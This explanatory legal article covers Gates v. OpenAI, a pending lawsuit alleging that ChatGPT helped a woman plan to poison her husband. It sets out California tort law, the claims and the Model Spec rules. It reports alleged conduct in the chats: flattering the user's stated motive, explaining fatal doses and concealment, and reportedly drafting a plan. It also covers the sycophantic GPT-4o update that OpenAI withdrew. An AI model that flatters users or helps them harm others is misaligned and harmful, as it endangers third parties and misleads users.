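# Gates v. OpenAI: the Model Spec and product liability claims in a poisoning lawsuit

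## How a California court decides whether a company must pay for an injury

*Gates v. OpenAI* is a civil lawsuit about an alleged poisoning. James Gates, a cybersecurity professional from Charlotte, North Carolina, is suing OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife, Cheryl Gates, plan to poison him and conceal it, and that the chatbot's answers breached the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI responded that safety is a top priority, that it banned the user and that it cooperated with law enforcement, according to 99.7 The Fox's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). The suit became public in November 2026 and is still pending.

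Most of Gates's claims belong to tort law, under which an injured person can seek money in court from whoever caused the injury. California judges developed much of that law in cases about ordinary goods, such as the stepladder in *Jiminez v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* Jesse Jiminez bought the ladder from Sears and was standing on the step below the top one, putting gifts in his garage attic, when the ladder broke. He broke his wrist and suffered permanent disabilities. A jury found for Sears, but the trial judge ordered a new trial. The California Supreme Court unanimously upheld that order in an opinion by Justice Peters (1971).

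### From complaint to verdict

A civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff (the person suing) states what he believes happened and the legal claims he is making. He does not have to prove anything yet. The defendant has 30 days after receiving the papers to respond, according to the legal publisher CEB. It can file an answer, which replies to each allegation and raises defenses, or a demurrer, which argues that the complaint is legally insufficient even if the facts it alleges are true.

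When ruling on a demurrer, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Suppose Jiminez alleges that Sears sold him a ladder with too deep a notch in the side rail, and that the rail snapped at the notch. Even if Sears is convinced that he fell on the ladder and broke it himself, the judge considers only whether Sears would be liable if his allegations were true. If so, the judge overrules the demurrer and the suit continues, although the court has not yet considered any evidence about the notch. Press reports that a judge has "allowed" a suit against a company often concern a ruling of this kind, which is not a finding about what the company did.

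The two sides then exchange evidence in a stage called discovery. They can send each other written questions, demand documents, question witnesses before trial and subpoena outsiders, as CEB explains in its account of California practice. Jiminez's lawyers might ask for the factory's drawings, its test results and complaints from other buyers. Discovery is especially important to plaintiffs who sue an AI company, because the company holds most of the records of how it trained and tested its model.

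After that, either side can move for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide all or part of the case without a trial. Allegations are usually no longer enough. The court looks at the evidence both sides have filed, as Justice Groban (2026) explained for the California Supreme Court in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*. If Jiminez has no evidence of anything wrong with the ladder, his case can end here. If his expert measured the notch at 3/16 of an inch and the company's expert measured it at 5/32, the judge cannot pick the more convincing expert, and a jury has to hear them both. Sometimes, though, a defendant uses the motion to make a purely legal argument, and the judge then takes the allegations as true, as on a demurrer.

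The plaintiffs in *Gilead* had taken an HIV drug made by Gilead Sciences and alleged that it injured their kidneys, bones or teeth. They conceded that the drug was not defective but claimed that Gilead had unreasonably delayed a safer alternative. The court ruled against them six to one and directed summary judgment for the company, ending a large case before trial (Daily Journal, *California Supreme Court shields drugmakers from liability over delayed safer drugs*, 2026).

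If a suit survives these motions and the parties do not settle, it goes to trial, where the plaintiff must prove what he alleged. The judge tells the jurors what the law is, and they must follow it even if they disagree with it. The jurors decide what happened, using only the evidence the judge has admitted. California judges explain these roles by reading jurors a standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 5000. Duties of the Judge and Jury* (2026). CACI is the state's official collection of civil jury instructions, and its definitions are a convenient guide to what a plaintiff has to prove.

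### Negligence

A company is liable in negligence if it owes someone a duty of care and harms them by failing to meet the standard of care. The standard of care is the care that a reasonable person or company would take in the same circumstances. To win, a plaintiff must prove all four elements of the claim: duty, breach, causation and damage.

The judge decides whether the company owed a duty of care. Under section 1714 of California's Civil Code, everyone must use ordinary care to avoid injuring others, and judges make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them. To decide whether to exempt a category of conduct, they weigh factors including how foreseeable the harm is, how closely it is connected to the defendant's conduct, and what burden a duty would place on defendants and the community. In a ladder case, the judge would consider whether careless ladder-making in general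 is likely enough to injure people who climb ladders, and the jury would consider what Sears knew about the particular ladder.

Duty is harder to decide when someone else directly caused the harm. A person generally has no duty to protect another from a third party, or to rescue them from danger, unless the two have a special relationship. But the no-rescue rule does not protect a defendant who put the plaintiff in peril, according to case law collected in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024). A neighbor who sees Jiminez climb a cracked ladder has no duty to warn him, but the company that made the ladder created the risk. Much in *Gates* depends on whether OpenAI is more like the neighbor or the ladder company. OpenAI can argue that any danger came from Cheryl Gates, while James Gates needs to persuade the court that ChatGPT's answers added to the danger.

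The jury normally decides breach, applying a standard that the judge formulates. In most cases that standard is no more precise than what a reasonably prudent person would do in like circumstances. For a product's design, Peters described weighing the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of the precaution. If a shallower notch or denser wood would have cost Sears little, and a broken rail can disable a construction worker, jurors may well think that a careful company would have spent the money. Jurors can also consider foreseeability again, but more narrowly, by asking whether this defendant should have expected this kind of accident. The judge decides breach only when reasonable people could not differ about the answer.

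Causation is also a jury question. The defendant's negligence must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm. Jiminez testified at trial that the ladder broke under him, but a defense expert thought that a sudden jolt had broken it, and that Jiminez could have caused the jolt by falling on it. If he fell first, a badly cut notch might not have contributed to his injury. Defendants can also argue that there was a superseding cause, a later event, such as another person's crime, that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability.

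Finally, damage means that the plaintiff suffered actual harm. The jury must decide whether the plaintiff was harmed and, if so, how much money to award for it. Jiminez had a broken wrist and permanent disabilities. Gates seeks an unspecified amount for physical, emotional and financial harm.

### Strict product liability

Someone like Jiminez once had to rely mainly on a negligence claim. The California Supreme Court described one such case, in which a worker fell about thirty feet because a rung collapsed on a ladder sold in 1929. He accused the manufacturer of negligent construction. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the same court adopted strict product liability. A manufacturer or seller is now liable for harm caused by a defective product, even if the company was not careless. One reason for this rule is that companies can spread the cost of accidents across all their customers,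 while an injured person cannot.

California recognizes three kinds of defect. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1202. Strict Liability* (2025) defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the maker's design or specifications, or from other typical units of the same product line. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every unit built to that design has it. Under the Council's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), failure to warn means the maker did not tell users about a risk that it knew of, or could have known of from the science accepted at the time.

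Jiminez's expert, a retired engineering professor, found three faults in the ladder: the steps had no nails at the ends, the notch was too deep and the wood had a low density. Jiminez would plead a manufacturing defect if the plan called for nails and the factory left them out of this one ladder. If the plan never included nails, he would plead a design defect, which California judges assess under tests from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). One of the defense's experts testified that nobody should ever use the ladder on soft soil, so Jiminez could also claim that the company should have warned buyers not to.

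Another ladder case shows a design defect more clearly. An aluminum extension ladder had rubber safety feet, but when a user leaned it against a wall the wrong way round, it rested on bare metal ends. It slid across a smooth concrete floor and knocked over a stepladder on which a plumber, Orville Johnson, was working, and he died of his injuries. An engineer testified that a small design change would have prevented the slip. In *Johnson v. Standard Brands Paint Co.*, Justice Tamura (1969) upheld a verdict for Johnson's widow and son against the store that had sold the ladder, although Johnson had neither bought it nor been using it. Strict liability can therefore protect bystanders. James Gates will want to rely on that principle, because his wife, not he, typed the questions.

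A plaintiff may need a negligence claim even though strict liability requires him to prove less. Under both theories, Peters explained, the plaintiff must prove that the product was defective when it left the defendant and that the defect injured him. In negligence he must also prove that carelessness produced the defect. Jiminez may still have lost because the trial judge refused to let the jury consider negligence. The jurors heard only about defects, so they could have decided that a ladder that is safe on hard ground is not defective, and stopped there. With instructions on negligence, they might have considered whether a careful manufacturer would have warned buyers about soft ground.

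A negligence claim would also have let Jiminez rely on *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". This doctrine lets jurors infer carelessness from the accident alone if accidents of that type probably result from someone's negligence and the defendant is probably the one responsible. A nearly new ladder that breaks in normal use meets those conditions, so Jiminez could have won even if the jury couldn't resolve the experts' dispute over the notch. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff does not have to choose between negligence and strict liability, which is why complaints against manufacturers so often include both.

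Groban wrote in *Gilead*, however, that a defect is an essential element of any products liability claim, whether the claim is for negligence or strict liability. The court expressed "substantial doubt" about the patients' broader theory but left open whether a manufacturer could ever be liable for a product that had no defect. If a court treats ChatGPT as a product, Gates will probably still have to identify what was defective about it.

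### Proof in civil and criminal cases

A civil plaintiff must persuade the jury that each thing he has to prove is more likely true than not. If the jurors cannot decide, he has failed to prove it. A criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard. Jurors hear both standards in *California Civil Jury Instruction CACI 200 Obligation to Prove More Likely True* (2023). Some facts in civil cases must be proved by "clear and convincing" evidence, an intermediate standard that requires the fact to be highly probable. That standard does not apply to the ordinary elements of negligence or product liability.

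Police in Charlotte arrested Cheryl Gates in October 2025. The charges included attempted murder and contaminating food or drink, according to the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *CMS Employee Charged with Attempted Murder* (2025). Prosecutors dropped both charges in April 2026 because they had insufficient evidence to prove an "overt act", a concrete step towards carrying out the crime. She faces no pending criminal charges.

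That decision does not bar her husband's suit. No judge or jury reached a verdict on whether she poisoned him. The two cases also involve different parties, since the state prosecuted Cheryl Gates and James Gates is suing OpenAI and Altman. They raise different questions as well, because the prosecutor did not need to show that a chatbot was defective or that its developer was careless. Similarly, if the police had suspected a neighbor of sawing partway through Jiminez's ladder and the prosecutor had dropped the case for lack of proof, Jiminez could still have sued Sears over the notch.

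Gates still has to show that his illness in July 2025 was probably a poisoning and that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in it. A lower standard of proof makes this easier, but the evidence has gaps. 99.7 The Fox reported that investigators lacked preserved physical evidence and medical documentation.

### The legal test and the evidence for it

What the law requires of a company is a separate question from what evidence a plaintiff may use to show that the company fell short. The two questions are easy to confuse when the evidence is itself a set of rules.

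At Jiminez's trial, the experts argued at length over whether the ladder met the American Standard Safety Code for ladders. His expert testified that it violated the code in three ways, and a defense expert testified that it complied. The jurors could consider the code in deciding whether the ladder was defective and unfit for its ordinary purpose, but the judge never told them that violating the code made a ladder legally defective. They could also conclude that the ladder met the code and was still dangerous.

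Suppose that Sears had its own workshop rule, stricter than the code, limiting notches to an eighth of an inch. Breaking that rule might suggest carelessness. But if the rule automatically became the standard of care, Sears would be worse off than a competitor that had never written one, and companies would have a reason to write fewer rules. Courts faced this problem long before chatbots, in cases about the internal rules of police departments and shops. The same problem arises with the Model Spec in a negligence claim. Gates can offer it as evidence of which risks OpenAI recognized and which precautions it thought practical, but the judge still formulates the standard of care.

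Manufacturing defects are a possible exception, because the law defines them partly by the maker's own specifications. If a court accepted the Model Spec as a specification of ChatGPT, an answer that departed from it could itself be the defect, and Gates would not have to prove carelessness. However, it is harder to check an answer against the Model Spec than a ladder against its factory drawing. The drawing gives exact measurements, such as the depth of a notch, whereas the Model Spec describes behavior in words, so two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer complies.

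## The Gates complaint: what it alleges and what it asks for

In the summer of 2025, James and Cheryl Gates had two young children and were heading for divorce. James claims that Cheryl spent part of that summer planning his murder with ChatGPT. It is established that police arrested her, that prosecutors charged her and later dropped the case, and that James is now suing OpenAI. OpenAI has confirmed that it banned her from its service. The rest consists of allegations that no court has tested.

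### The alleged sequence

Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* gives one of the fuller accounts of the complaint, *Gates v. OpenAI Inc.*, number CGC-26-641965. Cheryl Gates, a pediatric occupational therapist, first used ChatGPT for work and household questions and later asked it about her marriage. James Gates alleges that the chatbot "acted as an echo chamber and amplifier" for her mistrust. She came to believe that he was spying on her and planned to leave her and the children with nothing, beliefs he calls delusions.

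She then asked about a poisonous plant. According to the complaint, she presented her questions as a way to protect herself, saying her husband might feed it to her without her noticing. Screenshots filed with the complaint reportedly show ChatGPT explaining how much would be fatal and how someone might hide it. When she asked whether an autopsy would detect the poison, ChatGPT called this a "critical question" and told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason".

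That reply is useful to Gates because it praises a motive that ChatGPT had no way to check. But the user's cover story also helps OpenAI, which can argue that she lied to ChatGPT about who was in danger. Gates can answer that the questions didn't fit the story well, because someone who fears being poisoned mostly needs to know the symptoms, the treatment and whom to call. Still, a frightened person might also wonder whether her killer would be caught.

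Gates also alleges that ChatGPT crafted a "personalized plan" to help her kill him and get away with it, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. That would be much worse than answering general questions asked under a pretext, which is all the autopsy exchange shows. The full transcripts should show whether ChatGPT also wrote such a plan.

Gates says he fell violently ill in July 2025, with cardiac symptoms, abdominal pain, severe weakness and such confusion that he could not write a coherent text message. He did not know why. In September he found a handwritten note that listed substances and doses, some of them marked "lethal". It began with reminders to clear all conversations and log out of ChatGPT. If he can prove who wrote the note and when, the note connects ChatGPT to a plan without relying on the chat records.

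The reminders also suggest that some chats may be missing from her account. OpenAI may still have them, because from May to September 2025 a federal court order in the *New York Times* copyright suit required the company to preserve consumer chats that users had deleted.

Gates took his suspicions to the police, who arrested his wife on October 10, 2025. NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025) describes a warrant affidavit in which investigators alleged that she had used ChatGPT to research lethal and incapacitating drugs between July 8 and September 29. They also said her husband had provided evidence of a foreign substance in his drink, and of his incapacitation, on July 12 and August 18. They cited records from ChatGPT, Apple and Meta, and reported finding medications and equipment in her workspace at home. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

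The dates matter because a conversation can contribute only to a later poisoning. In the police chronology, the first incident came four days after the first research. If the exchange about the plant took place in September, it did not help cause an illness in July. The substances also differ, since police alleged that Cheryl Gates put prescription drugs in her husband's drink and the exchange quoted in the press is about a plant. Gates therefore needs chats about the drugs from before July 12 or, failing that, before August 18.

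The dates may also determine which model gave the answers. According to Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*, Gates blames GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in July 2025. On August 7 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default, though it soon gave paying users access to GPT-4o again. Gates may therefore have to prove which model his wife was using in conversations after August 7.

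### Why prosecutors dropped the charges

Prosecutors dropped both charges in April 2026 because they could not prove an overt act. In North Carolina, an attempt requires intent to commit the crime and an act beyond mere preparation. Chats, notes and purchases can be evidence of intent and preparation. The further act here would have been putting something in the drink, and proving that usually takes a sample or a medical test. Gates had not gone to a hospital or sought treatment, according to the affidavit. He had given police evidence about his drink, but investigators had no preserved physical evidence, according to 99.7 The Fox.

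North Carolina has no time limit for felony charges, so prosecutors could in principle charge Cheryl Gates again. She would be the most important witness in her husband's civil case, but she could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate her. California's Evidence Code forbids jurors from drawing any inference from a refusal. Gates may therefore have to prove what his wife did almost entirely from records, his own testimony and whatever the police collected.

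### The causes of action

A cause of action is a legal claim with its own list of things to prove. The complaint has nine of them against OpenAI and Altman, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). A related suit gives a good idea of what most of them probably are. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, attribute the Gates suit to Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy organization, and its co-counsel. The same organization represents Michael Lines, who is suing three OpenAI companies and Altman in the same court. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains seven claims:

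| Claim in *Lines* | What the plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, design defect | ChatGPT is a product, its design was defective, and the defect was a substantial factor in the harm. |
| Strict liability, failure to warn | OpenAI did not adequately warn of a danger that it knew of or could have known of, ordinary users would not have recognized the danger, and the missing warning was a substantial factor in the harm. |
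| Negligence, design defect | OpenAI did not use reasonable care in designing ChatGPT, and this was a substantial factor in the harm. |
| Negligence, failure to warn | A reasonable company would have warned of a danger that OpenAI knew of or should have known of, and the missing warning was a substantial factor in the harm. |
| Negligence, California Business Code | Usually, that the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the plaintiff from this kind of harm, and that the violation caused the harm. |
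| Violation of the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice cost the plaintiff money or property. |
| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI took on the task of protecting others and did it carelessly, which increased the risk or harmed someone who was relying on it. |

*Gates* has at least two claims that *Lines* does not. One may be a manufacturing defect claim, which is not on the *Lines* list. That claim would use the Model Spec most directly, as a specification that ChatGPT failed to meet. In the other claims, the Model Spec would only be evidence. In the negligence claims, it could help show that OpenAI had foreseen a user asking for help with violence. In the warning claims, it could help show that the company knew of the danger.

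The Model Spec is much less useful for the claim based on the Business Code. Under California's Evidence Code, breaking a statute, ordinance or regulation can create a presumption of negligence. A private company's rules do not count as any of these, so Gates would have to identify a law that OpenAI broke.

The UCL claim could treat the Model Spec as a public statement that misled people about how ChatGPT behaves. But Gates would have to show that he personally lost money or property because of the alleged deception, and it was his wife who used the product. Even if he showed this, the UCL would allow him only an injunction or restitution (the return of money a defendant wrongly obtained), not damages for his illness.

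Negligent undertaking is the claim that gives a company's promises the most weight. Someone who volunteers to protect others must do it with reasonable care, even if they had no duty to help. Gates could argue that OpenAI volunteered when it published rules against helping users hurt people and built systems to enforce them. OpenAI would probably answer that describing how a model should behave is not a promise to protect James Gates, who may never have heard of the rules.

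The California Supreme Court read this kind of claim narrowly in *Paz v. State of California* (2000). A developer had agreed to have traffic signals installed at a dangerous intersection, and a motorcyclist crashed there before they were installed. The court ruled against him because the delay had not made the intersection more dangerous than it already was. If a court decides that OpenAI's safeguards likewise only failed to reduce an existing danger, Gates loses on this claim. He needs to persuade the court that ChatGPT itself made his wife more dangerous by encouraging her suspicions and then answering her questions.

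### "Sycophantic co-conspirator"

According to news reports, Gates describes ChatGPT as a "sycophantic co-conspirator". "Sycophantic" is probably more important to his case than "co-conspirator". In California a civil conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a wrong, and a chatbot is not a legal person that can be held to an agreement. Gates could instead accuse OpenAI of aiding the crime, but he would ordinarily have to prove that the company actually knew what his wife intended, and nothing in the news coverage suggests that any employee read her chats at the time.

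Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or safety, and a developer can increase or reduce it through training. If OpenAI trained a model that too readily endorsed users' beliefs, Gates can call that a design defect without proving that anyone at the company knew about his wife. Law360 reports that he also accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety, which would explain why a company might tolerate a flattering model.

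OpenAI knew before the alleged poisoning that an update to GPT-4o had made the model too flattering. It withdrew the update for that reason in late April 2025, about ten weeks before the first research that police described. The withdrawal is good evidence that the risk was foreseeable. It is also evidence that the company acted when it saw the problem, so Gates will have to show that the model was still defective in July.

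### Altman's personal liability

Under California law, corporate officers and directors are personally liable for a wrong if they took part in it, authorized it, or directed it. Sam Altman is not liable for everything OpenAI does merely because he runs it.

The leading case, *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), also involved a crime by someone else. After a burglary, a woman in a Los Angeles condominium complex put up extra outdoor lights. The board of the owners' association ordered her to take them down. She cut the power to them, which also turned off her original outdoor lights, and that night an intruder raped and robbed her. She sued the association and the individual directors. The trial judge dismissed her suit on a demurrer, but the California Supreme Court allowed her negligence claims against both to go ahead.

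The court held that directors can be liable if they personally directed the harmful conduct, or if they knew or should have known that a hazard under their control could injure the plaintiff and carelessly failed to deal with it. The plaintiff must also show that a reasonably careful person who knew what the director knew would have acted differently. Frances T. had told the board about the burglary and asked to keep her lights, so its members knew about the danger to her in particular.

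Altman was much further from James Gates than those directors were from Frances T., and presumably had never heard of the Gates family. A claim that OpenAI cared too much about engagement is about company policy, and would not be enough unless Gates connected it to a decision by Altman. Other plaintiffs have alleged such a decision. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, alleges that Altman personally overrode safety objections and rushed GPT-4o to release in 2024. If Gates can prove something similar, he can connect Altman to a decision about the model he blames.

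Gates could also cite Altman's April 2025 post on X, which said that recent updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying" and that OpenAI was working on fixes. The post shows that Altman knew about the flattery. But under *Frances T.* the question is whether he knew or should have known that GPT-4o could injure someone, and an annoying chatbot is not obviously dangerous.

*United States Liability Insurance Co. v. Haidinger-Hayes* (1970) helps Gates a little. An insurance agency had carelessly set a premium too low, and the insurer lost money. The California Supreme Court upheld the judgment against the agency but reversed the one against its president. It observed that most cases holding people personally liable for taking part in a company's negligence involved physical injury. Gates alleges a physical injury, so Altman cannot rely on that distinction.

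### What Gates asks for

Gates seeks damages for physical, emotional and financial harm. The complaint doesn't name a sum because California's Code of Civil Procedure forbids plaintiffs in personal injury suits from stating one there. OpenAI can ask him for a figure separately.

Because Gates did not seek treatment at the time, his medical bills from the summer of 2025 may be small, and much of any compensation could be for the distress of discovering the note. California also allows punitive damages, but only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Against a corporation, the plaintiff must also trace the misconduct to an officer, director or managing agent. Altman's decisions would therefore matter to any request for punitive damages even if a judge dismissed him as a defendant.

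### OpenAI's response

When NTD asked OpenAI about the arrest in October 2025, the company did not respond before publication. After the suit attracted coverage a year later, a spokesperson said that safety was a top priority and added, "We banned this user and have provided information to law enforcement". In that statement, OpenAI neither accepted nor disputed Gates's description of the chats, and it did not give the date of the ban. If OpenAI banned Cheryl Gates before her arrest, its systems or staff may have noticed something wrong while the alleged plan was under way, and Gates will want to know what they noticed and whom they told. A ban after the arrest would reveal much less about what OpenAI knew.

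A later ban would also be harder to use in court. California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from proving negligence with precautions the defendant took after the event, since companies might otherwise hesitate to take them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability. Gates might therefore be able to use the ban to support his defect claims, but not to show that OpenAI was negligent.

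OpenAI's legal defense will probably go further than its press statement. Daily Pioneer reports that in other pending cases, chatbot companies have argued that a chatbot's output is protected speech and falls outside product liability law. They have also denied being directly responsible for their users' crimes.

### The filing date

Published accounts disagree about when Gates filed his complaint. Daily Pioneer and Hindustan Times reported that he filed it on a Thursday, which would be November 5, 2026. But Bernard and Hendrix had already linked to the complaint in an October 18 article for Tech Policy Press. They dated it October 14, the same day as three other suits against OpenAI in San Francisco.

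The October date is more likely to be right for the original complaint, because journalists could not have linked in October to a document that did not exist until November. But Tech Justice Law (2026) left Gates out of an October 16 press release announcing the other three suits, brought for Mathias Habib, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, which is some evidence for the later date. His lawyers may have submitted the complaint in October and the court may have finished processing it in November. They may also have filed a second version, or the November reporters may have mistaken the day the story spread for the day of filing. The court's filing record determines the legal filing date.

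The discrepancy is unlikely to affect the result. Californians generally have two years to sue over a personal injury, so a claim about an illness in July 2025 would be on time under either date. According to Bernard and Hendrix, Tech Justice Law expected its October suits to join the coordinated proceeding that already includes many of the ChatGPT cases in California's state courts.

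## What OpenAI's Model Spec said when the conversations took place

Gates's claim that ChatGPT broke OpenAI's rules depends on what those rules were in the summer of 2025. OpenAI first published the Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. It is mostly instructions for how the company's models should behave. Many come with short sample conversations in which OpenAI marks one reply as compliant and another as a violation.

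Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec. Dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from research, safety, policy, legal and other departments give input, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Because so many departments are involved, the company could not easily dismiss the document in court as one team's aspirations.

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec and tests them against it. But ChatGPT does not run the Spec as a program, and OpenAI uses different training methods for different kinds of behavior. One method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI developed it for its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, and GPT-4o, the model Gates blames, is not a reasoning model.

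The Model Spec covers only the model. Customers use a larger system that also includes monitoring, account bans and usage policies, which are OpenAI's rules for customers. A user can therefore break the usage policies by asking a question, even if the model's answer complies with the Model Spec.

### The chain of command

The Model Spec dated April 11, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions mainly by who gave them, in an order OpenAI calls the chain of command. OpenAI's own "platform" rules come first, then instructions from developers (the customers who build applications on OpenAI's models), then requests from users. A model should do what the user asks unless a platform rule or a developer's instruction forbids it.

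Neither developers nor users could override platform rules, which OpenAI mostly reserved for catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, illegal conduct and attempts to undermine the chain of command. If two platform rules conflicted, the model was to "default to inaction".

Much of the rest consists of defaults. A user can override a "user-level" default only by asking explicitly, while context alone can override a "guideline". A request to talk like a pirate, for example, overrides the guideline against swearing even if the user doesn't mention swearing. Someone who wants ChatGPT to insult them has to ask, because the default against abuse is at user level. The rule against giving instructions for building a bomb is not a default, so no request can override it.

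### Which version applied

The April 11 version matters most because it was the latest for most of the period in which, according to police, Cheryl Gates researched drugs on ChatGPT. OpenAI issued a revision dated September 12, 2025, more than three weeks after the last suspected poisoning.

The April version may not have shaped the model's answers. OpenAI instructed each model to follow the version it was trained on and to ignore earlier and later ones, and training can lag behind a revision. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and updated it repeatedly, so the model in use in July 2025 may have learned from an older version. Gates would need discovery to find out. The April version still establishes what OpenAI publicly described as the right behavior at the time.

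### The rules that matter

| Rule in the April 2025 text | Status | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Don't provide information hazards | Firm | Give no detailed, actionable steps for harming people. If the information also has legitimate uses, keep to neutral facts. |
| Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior | Firm | Refuse to help a user who has indicated an illicit purpose. |
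| Assume best intentions | Firm | Read ambiguous requests charitably, and refuse only when the chain of command requires it. |
| Try to prevent imminent real-world harm | Firm | Respond to a dangerous situation by suggesting safety precautions and giving generic advice. |
| Don't be sycophantic | User-level default | Avoid flattery, and do not change position just to agree with the user. |
| Support users in mental health discussions | User-level default | Be empathetic without normalizing harmful behavior. |

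The rule on information hazards does not depend on the user's motive. In OpenAI's example, the model may describe an illegal drug in general terms and explain its dangers, but may not give a recipe with precise quantities, even to someone with a historical interest.

The user's motive matters under the rule on illicit behavior. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, the model should do the arithmetic. If the user adds that he wants to buy enough explosives to build it, the model should refuse the same calculation. When the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should typically comply. It should never ask about the user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

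OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in 2024, made the instruction to assume good intentions a default. By April 2025 that instruction was a firm rule, while the instruction against sycophancy was only a default. OpenAI can cite that ranking as evidence that it deliberately chose to make ChatGPT treat users with less suspicion.

Still, a default applies until someone overrides it. Nothing in the press coverage suggests that Cheryl Gates told ChatGPT to flatter her, so the instruction against sycophancy applied to her chats. OpenAI also mentioned sycophancy in a firm rule about interpreting instructions, where it compared the model to a conscientious employee who doesn't say yes to everything. But it wrote there only that the model "may" push back.

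### Testing the autopsy reply against the rules

Cheryl Gates had said she feared being poisoned. When she asked ChatGPT about autopsies, it allegedly told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason". Daily Pioneer quotes only that sentence of the reply, and the result of the test below depends partly on what ChatGPT said next.

#### The case that it was a breach

OpenAI's example about shoplifting helps Gates. The model should tell a shopkeeper who wants to deter thieves which methods they use, without detailed instructions, but it should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting. A question about the symptoms of poisoning resembles the shopkeeper's, while a question about autopsies is closer to a request for those tips, because the answer is most useful to someone who expects to be a suspect.

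Gates can also rely on the rule about information hazards, which requires the model to leave out "strategic insights that could amplify the risk of harm" even when the information has legitimate uses. Whether a killing would escape detection is arguably such an insight, because a poisoner who expects not to be caught may be more willing to act.

The cover story doesn't necessarily excuse the answer. OpenAI anticipated that users might want prohibited help for a permissible goal, such as copying a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. In that case, the model should decline to help with the forgery but offer to help with the claim. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT could have declined the autopsy question and told a frightened wife how to recognize poisoning and whom to call.

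ChatGPT arguably had to offer safety advice in any case. A woman who believes that her husband may poison her is describing a dangerous situation, even if the danger is not yet imminent. In OpenAI's example of a user with a stranger lingering outside her home, the compliant reply begins by advising her to call the emergency services. If ChatGPT's full answer included no similar advice, it failed Cheryl Gates on her own account of the facts.

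Finally, the model praised her motive. It was supposed to take context and any available user history into account. If it had access to the earlier chats about her marriage, it had reason to be more cautious about her story.

#### The case that it was allowed

OpenAI can first argue that the user gave a lawful reason for her request, and that a firm rule in the Model Spec required ChatGPT to assume the best about ambiguous requests. Another rule barred it from questioning her to decide whether to refuse. Whether an autopsy would detect a plant poison is a general fact about forensic medicine, and the Spec allowed the model to give neutral facts even on dangerous subjects.

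OpenAI also accepted in the Model Spec that people would sometimes lie to get information. It considered withholding everything that could have a bad use impractical, and it classified such cases as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". It named action against the user's account as the remedy, and it did ban Cheryl Gates.

The praise even has some support in the Model Spec. In the section on mental health, OpenAI told the model to reinforce a user's positive behavior and suggested telling people that it takes strength to reach out. Reassuring a frightened person that she is right to ask is fairly similar. The detailed guidance on sycophancy is mainly about facts, opinions and feedback on a user's work. Complimenting a question doesn't change any facts, although it may still be flattery.

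#### Which reading is better

Gates has the better reading of the Model Spec on the substance of the answer. OpenAI introduced the duty to assume good intentions with the words "Beyond the specific limitations laid out in Stay in bounds", and the rule on information hazards is in the Stay in bounds chapter. Assuming that the user has good intentions therefore does not permit an answer that the chapter prohibits. If a court found that the two rules conflict, the instruction to default to inaction would also favor withholding the answer.

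That argument works only if ChatGPT gave her useful detail. A short, factual reply about autopsies, followed by advice to contact the police, would probably have complied with the Model Spec. The praise alone is a debatable breach of a default.

The other screenshots, about fatal amounts and concealment, may matter more. The reported explanation of how to hide the plant is the clearer violation, because ordinary safety literature often discusses dangerous amounts. If the transcripts also contain the "personalized plan" that Law360 describes, OpenAI would find it very hard to reconcile that plan with the April text, whatever reason the user gave.

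### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Weeks after OpenAI published the April text, an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, contrary to the text's instruction. OpenAI released the update late that month and withdrew it about a week later, conceding that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", according to Lawdragon (2026).

During training, a model receives scores for its answers and learns to produce answers that score well. In a postmortem from May 2, 2025, OpenAI said it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, the new score weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

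OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the results of its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. It later acknowledged that the update had gone beyond flattery and could validate users' doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive acts.

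Gates alleges something similar about his wife's chats. But OpenAI had restored an earlier GPT-4o before the alleged research began, so he cannot simply blame the withdrawn update and needs evidence about the version in use that July.

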